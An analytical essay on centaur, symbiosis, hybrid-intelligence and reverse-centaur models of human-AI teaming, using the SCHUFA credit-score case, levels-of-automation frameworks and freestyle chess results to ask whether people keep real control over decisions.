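# Centaur and symbiosis models of human-AI teaming, and whether they keep people in charge of decisions

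## What would it mean for people to keep primacy in decisions?

Human-AI teaming covers any arrangement in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the same task. A doctor might read scans alongside a detection program, or an office worker might draft reports with a chatbot. Several models describe how the two should share the work. The best known is the centaur, in which a person directs the work, makes the decisions, and uses AI for chosen parts of the job. Most of these models come with a promise that the person remains in charge.

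Human primacy is a stricter version of that promise. People have primacy in a decision when they set its goal, can change or stop it in practice, and answer for it. The formal right to accept or reject what the AI proposes, often called having the final say, is not enough, because a person can have that right and still have very little influence on the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with a case of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a German consumer, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells businesses scores that estimate how likely each consumer is to repay. SCHUFA computes a score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they have. OQ asked SCHUFA for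 the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The CJEU did not describe what happened inside the lender, but suppose a loan officer saw the score and signed the refusal. Did she make the decision? The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Based on that finding, the CJEU held that producing the score was already a decision under EU data protection law, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

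Under that condition, as Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), whether a score is a decision depends on how the bank uses it. OQ's score of 85.96% would be a decision at a bank that looks at nothing else, but only information at a bank that weighs it with other evidence. German courts have since had to determine how banks used such scores. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Bamberg Regional Court inferred in March 2025, from the score's commercial use and from letters that banks had written, that the score was the determining criterion, though it accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. Finding out who decided therefore requires examining the parts of the decision, because neither the software nor the signature reveals it.

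### The parts of a decision

Researchers divide primacy in decisions into different parts. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) separates the power to define goals from final authority over the choice. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026), on tutoring software, sets out a longer procedure: name the decision, list who takes part and whether each may choose, veto or override, describe how the options reach them, and say what evidence counts and who is accountable. Together, the two papers give five things an outsider could check: who sets the goal, who frames the problem and produces the options, who chooses, who can stop or reverse the choice, and who answers for it.

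In OQ's case, people rather than a program set the goal. Managers at the lender presumably wanted to lend to customers who would repay, but the loan officer had no part in setting that goal. "People keep primacy" can be true of a bank's board and false of the employee whose name is on the letter, so it helps to specify which people.

The score influenced the loan decision mostly by framing it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) places the start of authority well before the final choice, at the point where need is turned into a predicted cost, or risk into a probability. A lender could ask whether to lend to this woman, how much, and on what terms. With a score and a cutoff, the question becomes whether 85.96 is high enough, and a smaller loan, a guarantor or a check of the disputed entries will come up only if somebody thinks of them. Screen layout also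 affects who controls the decision. In the tutoring example, a prominent hint button, or a hint that appears by default after repeated errors, steers the learner towards accepting help, while having to ask for the hint gives effective control back to the learner. A pre-filled refusal letter would probably steer a loan officer towards refusal in much the same way.

The loan officer chose in the sense that she signed, which leaves open how much she decided. *Atria Dawn* (2026) has unusually direct figures on this question, because its researchers studied 56 participants using AI in project work and recorded separately who proposed an option and who selected it. For methods and parameters, the most common pattern was that the AI proposed and a human selected, which happened in 55.4% of decisions. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or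 scope. The paper takes this as a sign that heavy reliance on AI does not hand final decisions over to it. However, the figures are self-reported, and people who pick from options that someone else produced are in the loan officer's position. An 85.5% share of final choices is consistent with careful selection, but also with clicking on the first suggestion. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

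The officer could formally have stopped or reversed the refusal by approving the loan. OQ could contest the refusal, but without the factors and weights she could hardly tell which entry had counted against her. SCHUFA later told the court that it had already erased the score, but this did not get her the loan.

Nobody really took responsibility for the result. SCHUFA said the lender was responsible, but the CJEU noted that the lender generally could not have explained the score because it did not have the information. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, but the administrative court in Wiesbaden did not rule until November 2025 that SCHUFA owed her an individual explanation of the 85.96% score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

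Interviews with workers show the same split. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), clinicians who used diagnostic software kept both authority and accountability. "We make the final call," one said. Other workers had to explain a system's decisions to customers, and another group took instructions from a system. A loan officer who signs but cannot depart from the score is much closer to the workers who explain decisions than to the clinicians, though from outside her role looks like theirs.

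### What a real power to stop requires

The fourth part, the power to stop or reverse, is the one that organisations most often claim to have, and it is also the easiest to fake. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most careful account of what it takes. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. Their answer has four conditions:

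- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do and what would follow.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which requires that she is awake and paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

When inspecting an actual workplace, it is more practical to check whether people have information, time, competence and authority. Information makes up most of epistemic access, and authority is the organisational side of causal power. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it is mostly knowing what to do and being able to do it, but they doubt that a person without it could be effective. Too little time can weaken both epistemic access and causal power. Someone with a few seconds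 to react to a warning cannot find out what it means, and she may not manage to press the override button if it is available only for an instant.

A loan officer could have the final say, with her name on every refusal, and still lack all four of these. She might have no information about how the score was produced, because SCHUFA does not disclose it, and only two minutes per file. Her training might have covered the bank's software but not the ways in which credit scores go wrong. She might be allowed to enter an approval below the cutoff, but the head office ignores such entries unless a manager confirms them, and managers don't. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and their other example is a stop button that does not work.

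A pseudo-option is different from a real but unattractive option. If the officer could approve the loan but had to file a written justification each time, she would have the power to approve it but might not use it. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must report their overrides will sometimes let an output stand if they think they have no good explanation to offer. A bank could therefore use a reporting requirement to make its officers agree with the score more often, without forbidding overrides.

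Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this standard, the officer is not morally responsible for wrongly refusing OQ, even if the bank disciplines her for it. Holding people accountable does not give them control, and can just provide someone to blame.

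Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because it depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the fault. That is reasonable, but it also lets an organisation claim to meet the definition without saying by how much. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) tries to make the conditions more concrete by drawing on research into job design, on the idea that overseers who find their role meaningful are more likely to want to do it well. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described a growing number of automated workplaces in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do.

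### Loops, levels and stages

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until she approves each action. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. She is out of the loop if the system acts without her approval or supervision. For example, a loan officer who must sign every refusal is in the loop, while a supervisor who watches software send refusals and can press a button to halt it is on the loop. These terms don't indicate how much power a person has over the decisions. A supervisor with good information and a working halt button can have more power over refusals than an officer who signs two hundred of them a day.

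*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, provides a finer scale with ten levels. The table paraphrases the levels in the form that later became standard and applies each to a loan.

| Level | What the computer does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads the file and decides |
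| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every loan and term on offer |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Three offers remain |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Refuse" appears as the recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | One click sends the letter |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The officer gets a list of refusals |
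| 8 | Acts, and informs her only if she asks | She can look the refusals up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs her only if its program selects the case | She sees the refusals that the software flags |
| 10 | Acts without any human part | Nobody at the lender sees the refusal |

Roughly, levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop, and level 6 puts her on the loop. From level 7 upward, she is still on the loop only if she learns of the action while she can undo it.

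The scale has one dimension, so every step up in automation looks like a step down in human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that trade-off and treats control and automation as two separate axes, as Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation but leaves the photographer in close control of the picture. Human control therefore depends on which parts of the task the machine takes over.

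Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An earlier paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), describes a test of several ways of dividing a control task between operator and computer. Researchers hoped at the time that intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved. For a loan, the four stages are collecting payment records, computing the score, choosing to lend or refuse, and sending the letter. SCHUFA automated the scoring and left the choice to the lender, so the model would show a human at the decision stage.

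Yet the analysis can settle the choice. Suppose the officer refuses every applicant whose score *s* is below a cutoff *c*. Once the bank has fixed *c*, all differences between applicants' outcomes come from *s*. Replacing the officer with a colleague who follows the same rule would change no outcomes, while changing the weights inside the score would change many. The officer could break this dependence by learning something about the applicant that the score leaves out, or by finding a reason to distrust the score in this case. Both would require access to the first two stages, which she doesn't have. Machine outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*), and the cutoff is such a rule, written by people at the bank.

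Even an officer who reads the file may not read it independently. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a defendant's high risk score and then becomes more alert to details of the case that support it.

This is hard to measure from records alone, because officers who agree with the score in almost all cases may be copying it, or they may be checking each file and finding that the score was right. Their decisions would differ only when the score is wrong, which is why experiments on automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's bad advice) plant errors on purpose.

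### Performance is a separate question

A lender will mostly want to know whether the officer and the score together make better decisions. Let *H* be the share of decisions the person gets right alone, *A* the share the AI gets right alone, and *T* the share they get right together. Augmentation means *T* > *H*, so the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy means *T* is greater than both *H* and *A*. (Tong instead uses "augmentation" for a tradition of building AI as a tool, and "negative synergy" for a team that does worse than the AI alone.) Two capable parties do not necessarily achieve synergy. It depends on complementarity, the fit between human and machine abilities, which Yasseri and colleagues call "an empirical achievement".

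Neither measure tracks primacy. Suppose, hypothetically, that the officer alone is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the score is right in 85. If she copies the score every time, the team gets 85, which is a large augmentation even though she has decided nothing. If she ignores the score, she decides everything and the team gets 70. If she sometimes overrides the score, and is wrong more often than right when she does, the team might get 78, which is still augmentation, although the bank would do better using the score alone.

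Synergy seems safer for primacy because a team can beat the AI only if the person changes some of its answers, but she may be able to do so only within narrow limits. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the program uses it without consulting a person. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, people and the program together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set than when she could choose freely. Her judgement contributes to those results, but the program determines which cases reach her and which answers she may give. Whoever set the probability, and can change it, has more control over the outcomes than she does.

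All three letters also depend on someone having settled what counts as a right decision. Lenders usually judge a decision by whether the loan is repaid, but an applicant like OQ, once refused, never gets the chance to show that the refusal was a mistake.

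## How do the centaur, symbiosis and hybrid models divide a decision?

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He was the only subject, and he soon kept less detailed records than he had planned because record-keeping was becoming his main activity. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time had gone into getting ready to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

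Licklider's notes about his own work are weak evidence about scientists in general, as he more or less admitted. But he found that his choice of what to attempt had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on how much clerical work it would take. The limits of his tools were therefore influencing which problems he worked on even before he had a computer to help with them.

Licklider proposed giving the clerical work to the machine. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the computer's contributions. They would also handle very unlikely situations and fill the gaps where the program had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. It could also evaluate a suggested course of action when there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It could do some diagnosis and pattern recognition,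 but Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those two tasks.

Tong calls Licklider's symbiosis a co-equal partnership and traces the idea of AI as a teammate back to it. Licklider's text supports that reading only weakly. He wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague, but he was explaining how closely the two would have to be coupled, and his list of tasks leaves people in charge of the goals and the evaluation.

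Licklider's division of labour is less firm than his summary suggests, however. He writes in the summary that people will set the goals, but in the body of the paper he adds the qualification "at least in the early years". He also expected the human and computer contributions to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. For example, a man and a computer might both find relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest the course of action that the man already favoured. A record of that session would not show whether he had made the decision himself or followed the computer.

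Licklider also thought that symbiosis might be temporary, because machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Human primacy in his scheme therefore seems to depend on whether people or machines do each task better. If machines became better at choosing goals, the paper would offer no reason for people to keep that role. Licklider did not discuss who may stop the computer or who answers for a joint decision that goes wrong.

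### Augmentation and brain implants

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) gave the person a more central role. He wanted to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it for their own purposes, and solve it. His sense of augmentation is broader than *T* > *H*, because he counted better understanding as a gain in itself.

In Engelbart's example, an architect works with a computer called a "clerk". The architect thinks up the layouts himself and enters the floors and walls. The clerk draws them but never proposes a building itself. When the architect checks whether glare from the windows might blind a driver, the clerk computes that one window will reflect onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

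Engelbart treated the person, together with his language, tools, methods and training, as a single system. Part of that system is what he called executive capability, the ability to plan, select and supervise all the smaller steps. Engelbart assumed that the person would make the key decision based on his understanding at that moment. Everything the system had done before then served to develop that understanding. A person who has the final say over an answer can still fail this demanding standard if, like the loan officer who sees only a score, he understands the problem no better than before.

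Engelbart hypothesised that the means people use to manipulate symbols outside their heads directly affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He tied a pencil to a brick, found that writing with it was slower, less precise and more tiring, and asked how a civilisation with only such pencils would have developed. If his hypothesis is right, the clerk has some part in framing the design even when it draws only what the architect requests, because the architect will probably try more of the shapes that are easy to enter.

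Brain-computer interfaces make close coupling physical by connecting a computer to the nervous system. Wordorigins.org's *centaur / reverse centaur* (2026) reprints a passage from a 1969 conference paper by W. Grey Walter, whose group had already experimented with controlling a computer using the electric waves that precede a voluntary decision. He thought implanted electrodes would improve the control and imagined that such work might lead to a "cybernetic Centaur or even Minotaur". More recently, Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink develops brain implants, has promoted them as a way for people to keep up with AI.

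A faster connection would help with the difference in speed between people and computers, which Licklider listed among the obstacles to symbiosis, but it would not settle who decides. Suppose an implant let the architect call up a drawing just by intending to. He would still be framing the design, but the same connection could also bring him suggestions faster than he could assess them, and he might struggle to tell them from his own ideas. In Grey Walter's version, if the computer acts on a signal that comes before the decision, the person also needs some way to stop it between the signal and the act.

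### Two meanings of "centaur"

In Greek myth, a centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body, so the metaphor implies that the head directs and the body supplies the power. Writers were applying the image to people in fast machines by the 1920s, and around 2000 chess players adopted the word for a person playing with a computer's help. In the general model that grew out of this, a person sets the goal, frames the problem, chooses which parts of the work AI will do, and accepts or rejects the results.

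Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use the same word for a trained model that has absorbed human intuition. They compare the difference to two businesses that either form a partnership or merge. In the usual methods for keeping a human in the loop, they argue, the person serves the algorithm by labelling its data or arranging its training examples. A centaur learns directly from people's subjective judgements. In the general version, developers build one in three steps:

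1. They train a model on ordinary data, which gives it parameters *θ*_M.
2. They train another model on records of human preferences, opinions or decisions, which gives it parameters *θ*_H.
3. They choose the parameters *γ* of a combined model to minimise a loss *L*(*γ*; *θ*_M, *θ*_H), subject to the limits *C*(*γ*, *θ*_M) ≤ *c*₁ and *C*(*γ*, *θ*_H) ≤ *c*₂.

The limits restrict how far the combined model may follow human intuition, which is sometimes wrong. Some variants skip one of the first two steps.

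Saghafian's laboratory worked with the Mayo Clinic on a centaur model for reducing readmissions after transplants. In the laboratory's technique, a program learns to predict what experts would say about a patient, and the main model uses that prediction as another input. The centaur performed best, followed by the algorithm without human input and then the human experts, so the experts' intuition improved the result even though the experts alone performed worst.

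But those experts don't make decisions about new patients. The program applies a prediction of their judgement, and the developers choose the loss that training minimises. An algorithm can also set the limits on human influence during training. Saghafian and Idan write that their approach treats both parties as equals and gives neither the lead in advance, but in their equations only the models learn. They do sketch a two-way scheme for language models, in which a person describes a task, a program drafts the prompt, and the person corrects it before use.

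A physician at the bedside can still reject the centaur's recommendation. The laboratory found that physicians were more willing to consider the centaur's advice than advice from a pure AI model. That is good if the centaur's advice is better, but it isn't evidence that the physicians have more control.

For chatbots, one meaning of "centaur" can apply when the other does not. Saghafian and Idan count GPT-4 as a centaur because OpenAI tuned it on people's preferences between answers. They do not count o1, a later OpenAI model, as a full centaur, because they define intuition as unconscious and take o1's human input to be written-out reasoning. By this standard, someone who pastes GPT-4's answer into a report without reading it has used a centaur. The ordinary sense of the word does not cover this case, because nobody directed the work.

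### Hybrid intelligence

Saghafian and Idan treat mutual learning between human and machine as a defining feature of centaurs, although in their equations only models learn. Some researchers on hybrid intelligence, the study of how to combine human and machine abilities, require the people to learn as well. In *The future of human-AI collaboration*, Dellermann, Calma and colleagues (2019) define hybrid intelligence systems by three properties: they combine human and artificial intelligence to reach complex goals, they get better results than either could alone, and they "continuously improve by learning from each other". The second property amounts to synergy, so nobody can call a new system hybrid intelligence until they have measured its performance.

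*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) quotes a different definition from Akata and colleagues (2020), who want people and machines to reach goals that neither could reach alone, while "augmenting human intellect and capabilities instead of replacing them". They do not make mutual learning a condition, although adaptation is one of their four research themes, along with collaboration, responsibility and explanation.

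Most systems that combine human and machine intelligence would fail the requirement that both sides keep learning. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) gives the example of Teachable Machine, a program that lets a user train a classifier by supplying examples and checking the results. The user learns nothing new by teaching the classifier, so the program would not qualify. It is fair to criticize the label for excluding so much, but the condition is still a useful test because Dellermann and colleagues propose measuring what people learn as well as the results of the whole system. An employer could measure this learning by asking staff to perform the task without AI at the start and again a year later.

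Neither definition specifies who sets the goal, who chooses, or who can stop the system. The phrase "instead of replacing them" comes closest, but a person can keep her job and learn from the system every day while having less say in decisions each year.

Mutual learning can also make a person's judgement a weaker check on the program. Suppose a loan officer works with a scoring program that retrains on her decisions. She might learn from it which payment histories predict trouble, or she might come to see applicants only in terms of the program's categories. In either case, she and the program would agree more often.

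### Jadad's spectrum

Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, sorts arrangements into five positions by who does the work of leading, which means framing the problem, generating options, challenging them, redirecting or deciding, and answering for the result.

- Pure human: people keep AI out because it would make the outcome worse. A board chair explains a grave decision to families after a catastrophe.
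- Centaur: a person frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority, while AI adds analysis and options. A chief executive has AI generate scenarios before she picks a direction.
- Co-equal: the person and the AI can each change the course of the work. A researcher and an advanced reasoning system develop lines of inquiry together over several weeks.
- Minotaur: AI drives the work, while people supervise, handle exceptions, hold a formal override or carry the accountability. A hospital's triage system sets the default priorities, and clinicians have a limited power to change them.
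- Pure AI: people stay out because they would make the outcome worse. Software executes high-frequency trades faster than any person could react.

Each position applies to a single decision, task or function, which Jadad calls a bounded mandate. A hospital could be a centaur when it plans its budget and a minotaur in its emergency department. He distinguishes co-equal work from a strong centaur by whether the AI can redirect the work, for instance by changing what counts as evidence, which even a very influential AI may be unable to do.

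Jadad's main worry is that authority will shift to the AI while people still describe it as human. An organisation can drift from centaur to minotaur as its system becomes more capable and people challenge it less, while "titles, committees, and sign-offs stay stubbornly human-centered". One of his centaurs is an investment committee chair who uses AI to stress-test options. If, after a year, her analysts had learned which proposals fail the test and stopped bringing them, she would still decide on every proposal she saw and the minutes would look the same, but the AI would have a large part in determining which proposals reached her.

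Jadad does not regard all movement along the spectrum as a loss. If a leader keeps overriding the system in one class of cases, the system may adjust its thresholds while she refines her rules for judging it. Jadad calls the capacity for this joint adjustment co-adaptability. He also expects outside pressures to push organisations along the spectrum. Competition for speed and scale favours handing more initiative to AI, and teams in high-liability work sometimes have a person sign off on a process that AI leads.

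Jadad's framework is conceptual. He has no data of his own on how often authority drifts or whether leaders fail to notice, and he supports the framework with a rapid literature review that he does not present as complete. He also allows that the positions may make no consistent difference to performance. His warning is best treated as a plausible hypothesis that somebody could test by comparing an organisation's sign-offs with what actually changed its decisions.

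Jadad's spectrum is also inconsistent. He defines the three middle positions by who leads the work, but the two ends, pure human and pure AI, by what would make the outcome worse. Many decisions involve no AI because nobody has bought any, and a company may remove people because they are expensive, even if they were improving the results. Those cases have no obvious place on the spectrum, because it mixes influence with performance. Jadad also cites Saghafian and Idan for centaur combinations "under human direction", but their definition doesn't require human direction.

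### Reverse centaurs

A reverse centaur is a worker whom a machine directs to do tasks too difficult to automate. The writer Cory Doctorow popularised the term from April 2022, but *centaur / reverse centaur* traces it to a September 2021 article in the journal PLOS One. According to that article, software can organise taxi drivers more easily than it can drive a taxi, so companies will be tempted to create such jobs by automating the management and keeping the drivers on low wages. An employee who has to check a program's output as fast as the program produces it would be another example.

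Licklider noticed the same thing in 1960. He wrote that the men who remained in some large computer systems were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He considered these systems failed attempts at full automation rather than symbiosis, and suggested calling them "humanly extended machines".

The same job can fit the descriptions of both a centaur and a reverse centaur. For example, a company whose app gives a taxi driver her passengers and routes could truthfully call her a centaur, because she controls the vehicle, gets information about traffic and demand from the app, and can leave the suggested route whenever she judges it unsafe. The driver could also truthfully call herself a reverse centaur, because the app picks her passengers, sets the price, times each trip and sends her less work if she declines too many trips, while she does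 the driving because the software can't.

Jadad's bounded mandates resolve most of this. The driver leads in deciding how to cross a junction, and the app assists. The app leads in deciding whom she carries and at what fare, and she carries out the result. The company's description is accurate about the junction, but people who hear it will probably think it covers the whole job. The app isn't really in charge of the fares either, since managers at the company chose its targets. People may therefore be in charge of the business even if the driver has very little control over her working day.

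### Is an AI system a teammate?

Researchers who study teams of people and autonomous software have a practical reason to call the software a "teammate". Research on human teams has linked better performance to shared mental models, a common understanding that lets members coordinate without constant discussion. Tong describes that researchers have extended this idea to teams that include an AI. The members need to agree on the task, how the equipment works and where it fails, what each member is good at, who does what, and when to intervene. Designers who think in these terms will want a program to disclose its weaknesses. In one of Tong's examples, a program flags an unusual data point and adds that it is over-sensitive to noise in that type of data.

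Ben Shneiderman, who treats human control and automation as separate axes, wants designers to drop the word "teammate" and talk instead of "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices". In Tong's account, the teammate metaphor makes responsibility unclear and leads to designs that mimic human sociability, while the tool metaphor encourages predictable results and clear responsibility.

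This objection has considerable merit. A human teammate can refuse an order, suffers if she is disgraced, and usually has purposes of her own. An AI product does what a company built it to do, on terms that an employer accepted. Suppose a hospital's "AI teammate" fails to flag a dangerous dose. The software can't be held accountable in any useful sense. If the incident report describes a breakdown in teamwork, only the nurse is left to blame, because the vendor and the managers who bought the product weren't part of the team.

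Defenders of the word can reply that it describes how work is coordinated and doesn't commit anyone to giving software any standing. Jadad makes this argument about co-equal work, which he defines as implying neither equal legal authority nor personhood, and he expects formal responsibility to stay with people in most organisations. Defenders can also point out that calling something a tool doesn't guarantee clear responsibility. SCHUFA presented its score much as a toolmaker would, yet nobody really took responsibility for OQ's refusal.

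The reply is good enough for research on coordination but much weaker for job descriptions, advertising and incident reports, where most readers will take "teammate" in its ordinary sense. The research doesn't depend on the word. A pilot needs an accurate idea of what the autopilot will do next, and she can have one without thinking of it as a colleague.

### The models compared

The table compares the models on each part of a decision. "Open" means that the label applies however people arrange that part. A "yes" in the last column means that the model requires human primacy by definition, but this does not prove that an organisation using the label gives humans primacy in practice.

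| Model | Sets the goal | Frames and produces options | Chooses | Can stop or reverse | Answers | Human primacy by definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis (Licklider) | People, at least at first | People frame; both supply options | People judge the results | Open | Open | Partly, and perhaps only for a time |
| Augmentation (Engelbart) | The person | The person, under the influence of the tools | The person | The person, by implication | Open | Mostly |
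| Brain-computer interface | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Centaur, as a way of working | The person | The person frames; AI adds options | The person | The person | The person | Yes |
| Centaur, as a trained model (Saghafian and Idan) | Developers | The model | The model, or a user who reviews its advice | Open | Open | Open |
| Hybrid intelligence | Open | Both | Open | Open | Open | Open |
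| Pure human (Jadad) | People | People | People | People | People | Yes |
| Co-equal (Jadad) | Open | Both | Both | Both can redirect | People, in most organisations | Open |
| Minotaur (Jadad) | Open | Mostly the AI | The AI, outside exceptional cases | People, within limits | People, formally | No |
| Pure AI (Jadad) | People who design the system | The AI | The AI | People outside the loop | People who govern it | No |
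| Reverse centaur | The employer | The machine | The machine | The employer | Open | Not for the worker |
| Teammate | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

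## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

The chess players who adopted the word "centaur" around 2000 left an unusually good record of how well people and computers play together, because tournaments publish their results and anyone can check the moves later with a stronger program.

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He then proposed "advanced chess," in which both players would use computers. The AI researcher Donald Michie had suggested something similar in 1972. Kasparov played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game, a database of about a million earlier games, and the chess engine Fritz 5, a program that searches for good moves and evaluates positions. They agreed to consult the database only in the third and fourth games and to use the engine alone in the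 others. The match ended 3–3.

A player in these matches usually thought of a plan, entered the moves he was considering, and had the engine check them for blunders. The engine often rated two moves as equal, and then he had to choose between them himself. He could also ignore the engine and play any legal move.

### The freestyle tournaments

Freestyle chess dropped most of the remaining restrictions. Teams could have several members and use any programs or advice within the time limit. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, between 2005 and 2008.

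Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first Freestyle tournament under the name ZackS, using three computers, although many people had expected grandmasters to win (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players, whereas grandmasters usually have ratings above 2500. During the event, everybody assumed that ZackS included a grandmaster, and one rumour named Kasparov, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Stephen and Cramton's own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, lists a master's degree in statistics among Stephen's qualifications.

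Computers playing without human help did badly in the Freestyle tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with up to 32 processors and special chess hardware, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. The last machine playing without human help then lost badly to a grandmaster using a weaker computer.

Kasparov later concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong humans with machines and a worse process. This became the most quoted lesson of centaur chess, but it rests on very little evidence. Nobody gave the same process to a grandmaster, or a different one to Cramton and Stephen, so the tournament results can't separate the effect of their process from that of their three computers or luck. An entry that used Hydra won the second event.

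Hardware probably wasn't the whole explanation, though. A Danish mathematician with a rating of 2163 reached a later final on his own with a below-average computer, and he said at least one other finalist had qualified with a worse one. Some people also did well repeatedly. Eros Riccio of Italy won the eighth PAL/CSS event and led a ranking of centaurs covering tournaments from 2005 to 2013. If the people had contributed nothing, he would have needed better equipment than everyone else for years.

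### What the players contributed

Humans contributed partly by deciding which engine to trust when several gave conflicting advice. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), they usually did this rather than add their own chess judgement to the machine's. This would explain how two club players could beat grandmasters, since knowing how different engines behave is a separate skill from playing well.

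Players also prepared openings and steered games towards positions that engines evaluated wrongly. The clearest examples come from correspondence chess, in which a game can last more than a year and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won its 32nd world championship, describes several in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game he reached a position where an opening manual recommended castling. The engines of the time also rated castling best, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards realised that the extra pawn was worthless there, since the opponent could block its path on the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, which kept the rooks on the board in the endgame, and won on move 77.

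Edwards had prepared another surprise before the game started, a new move that at first seemed to lose a piece. Engines that searched only a few moves ahead also misjudged it. He calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". In both games he framed the problem and the engine checked his answer, which is close to how the centaur model is supposed to work.

### Regan's comparison with computers alone

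Tournament results depend on a small number of games, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves themselves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Regan had a later engine, Stockfish 4, analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS events and from tournaments between computers. Each data point was one performance of at least 100 moves. He used three measures:

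- Move-matching: the share of a player's moves that were also Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error: the average of *b* − *p*, where *b* is Stockfish's evaluation of the best move and *p* is its evaluation of the move played.
- Scaled error: the same average, but with each error counted in proportion to how lopsided the position was, because players make larger raw errors when they are already ahead or behind.

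The error measures left out positions in which one side was ahead by the equivalent of more than three pawns.

Regan compared 850 freestyle data points with 849 from computers that played alone in the same years, 425 from international competitions and 424 from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the top 100 performances in move-matching, compared with the roughly 50 expected if the two groups had been equally good. On both error measures, however, the teams did "not quite break even", because the CEGT engines made such small errors. When Regan included computers from the next five years, the teams kept their lead in move-matching and moved towards parity on error.

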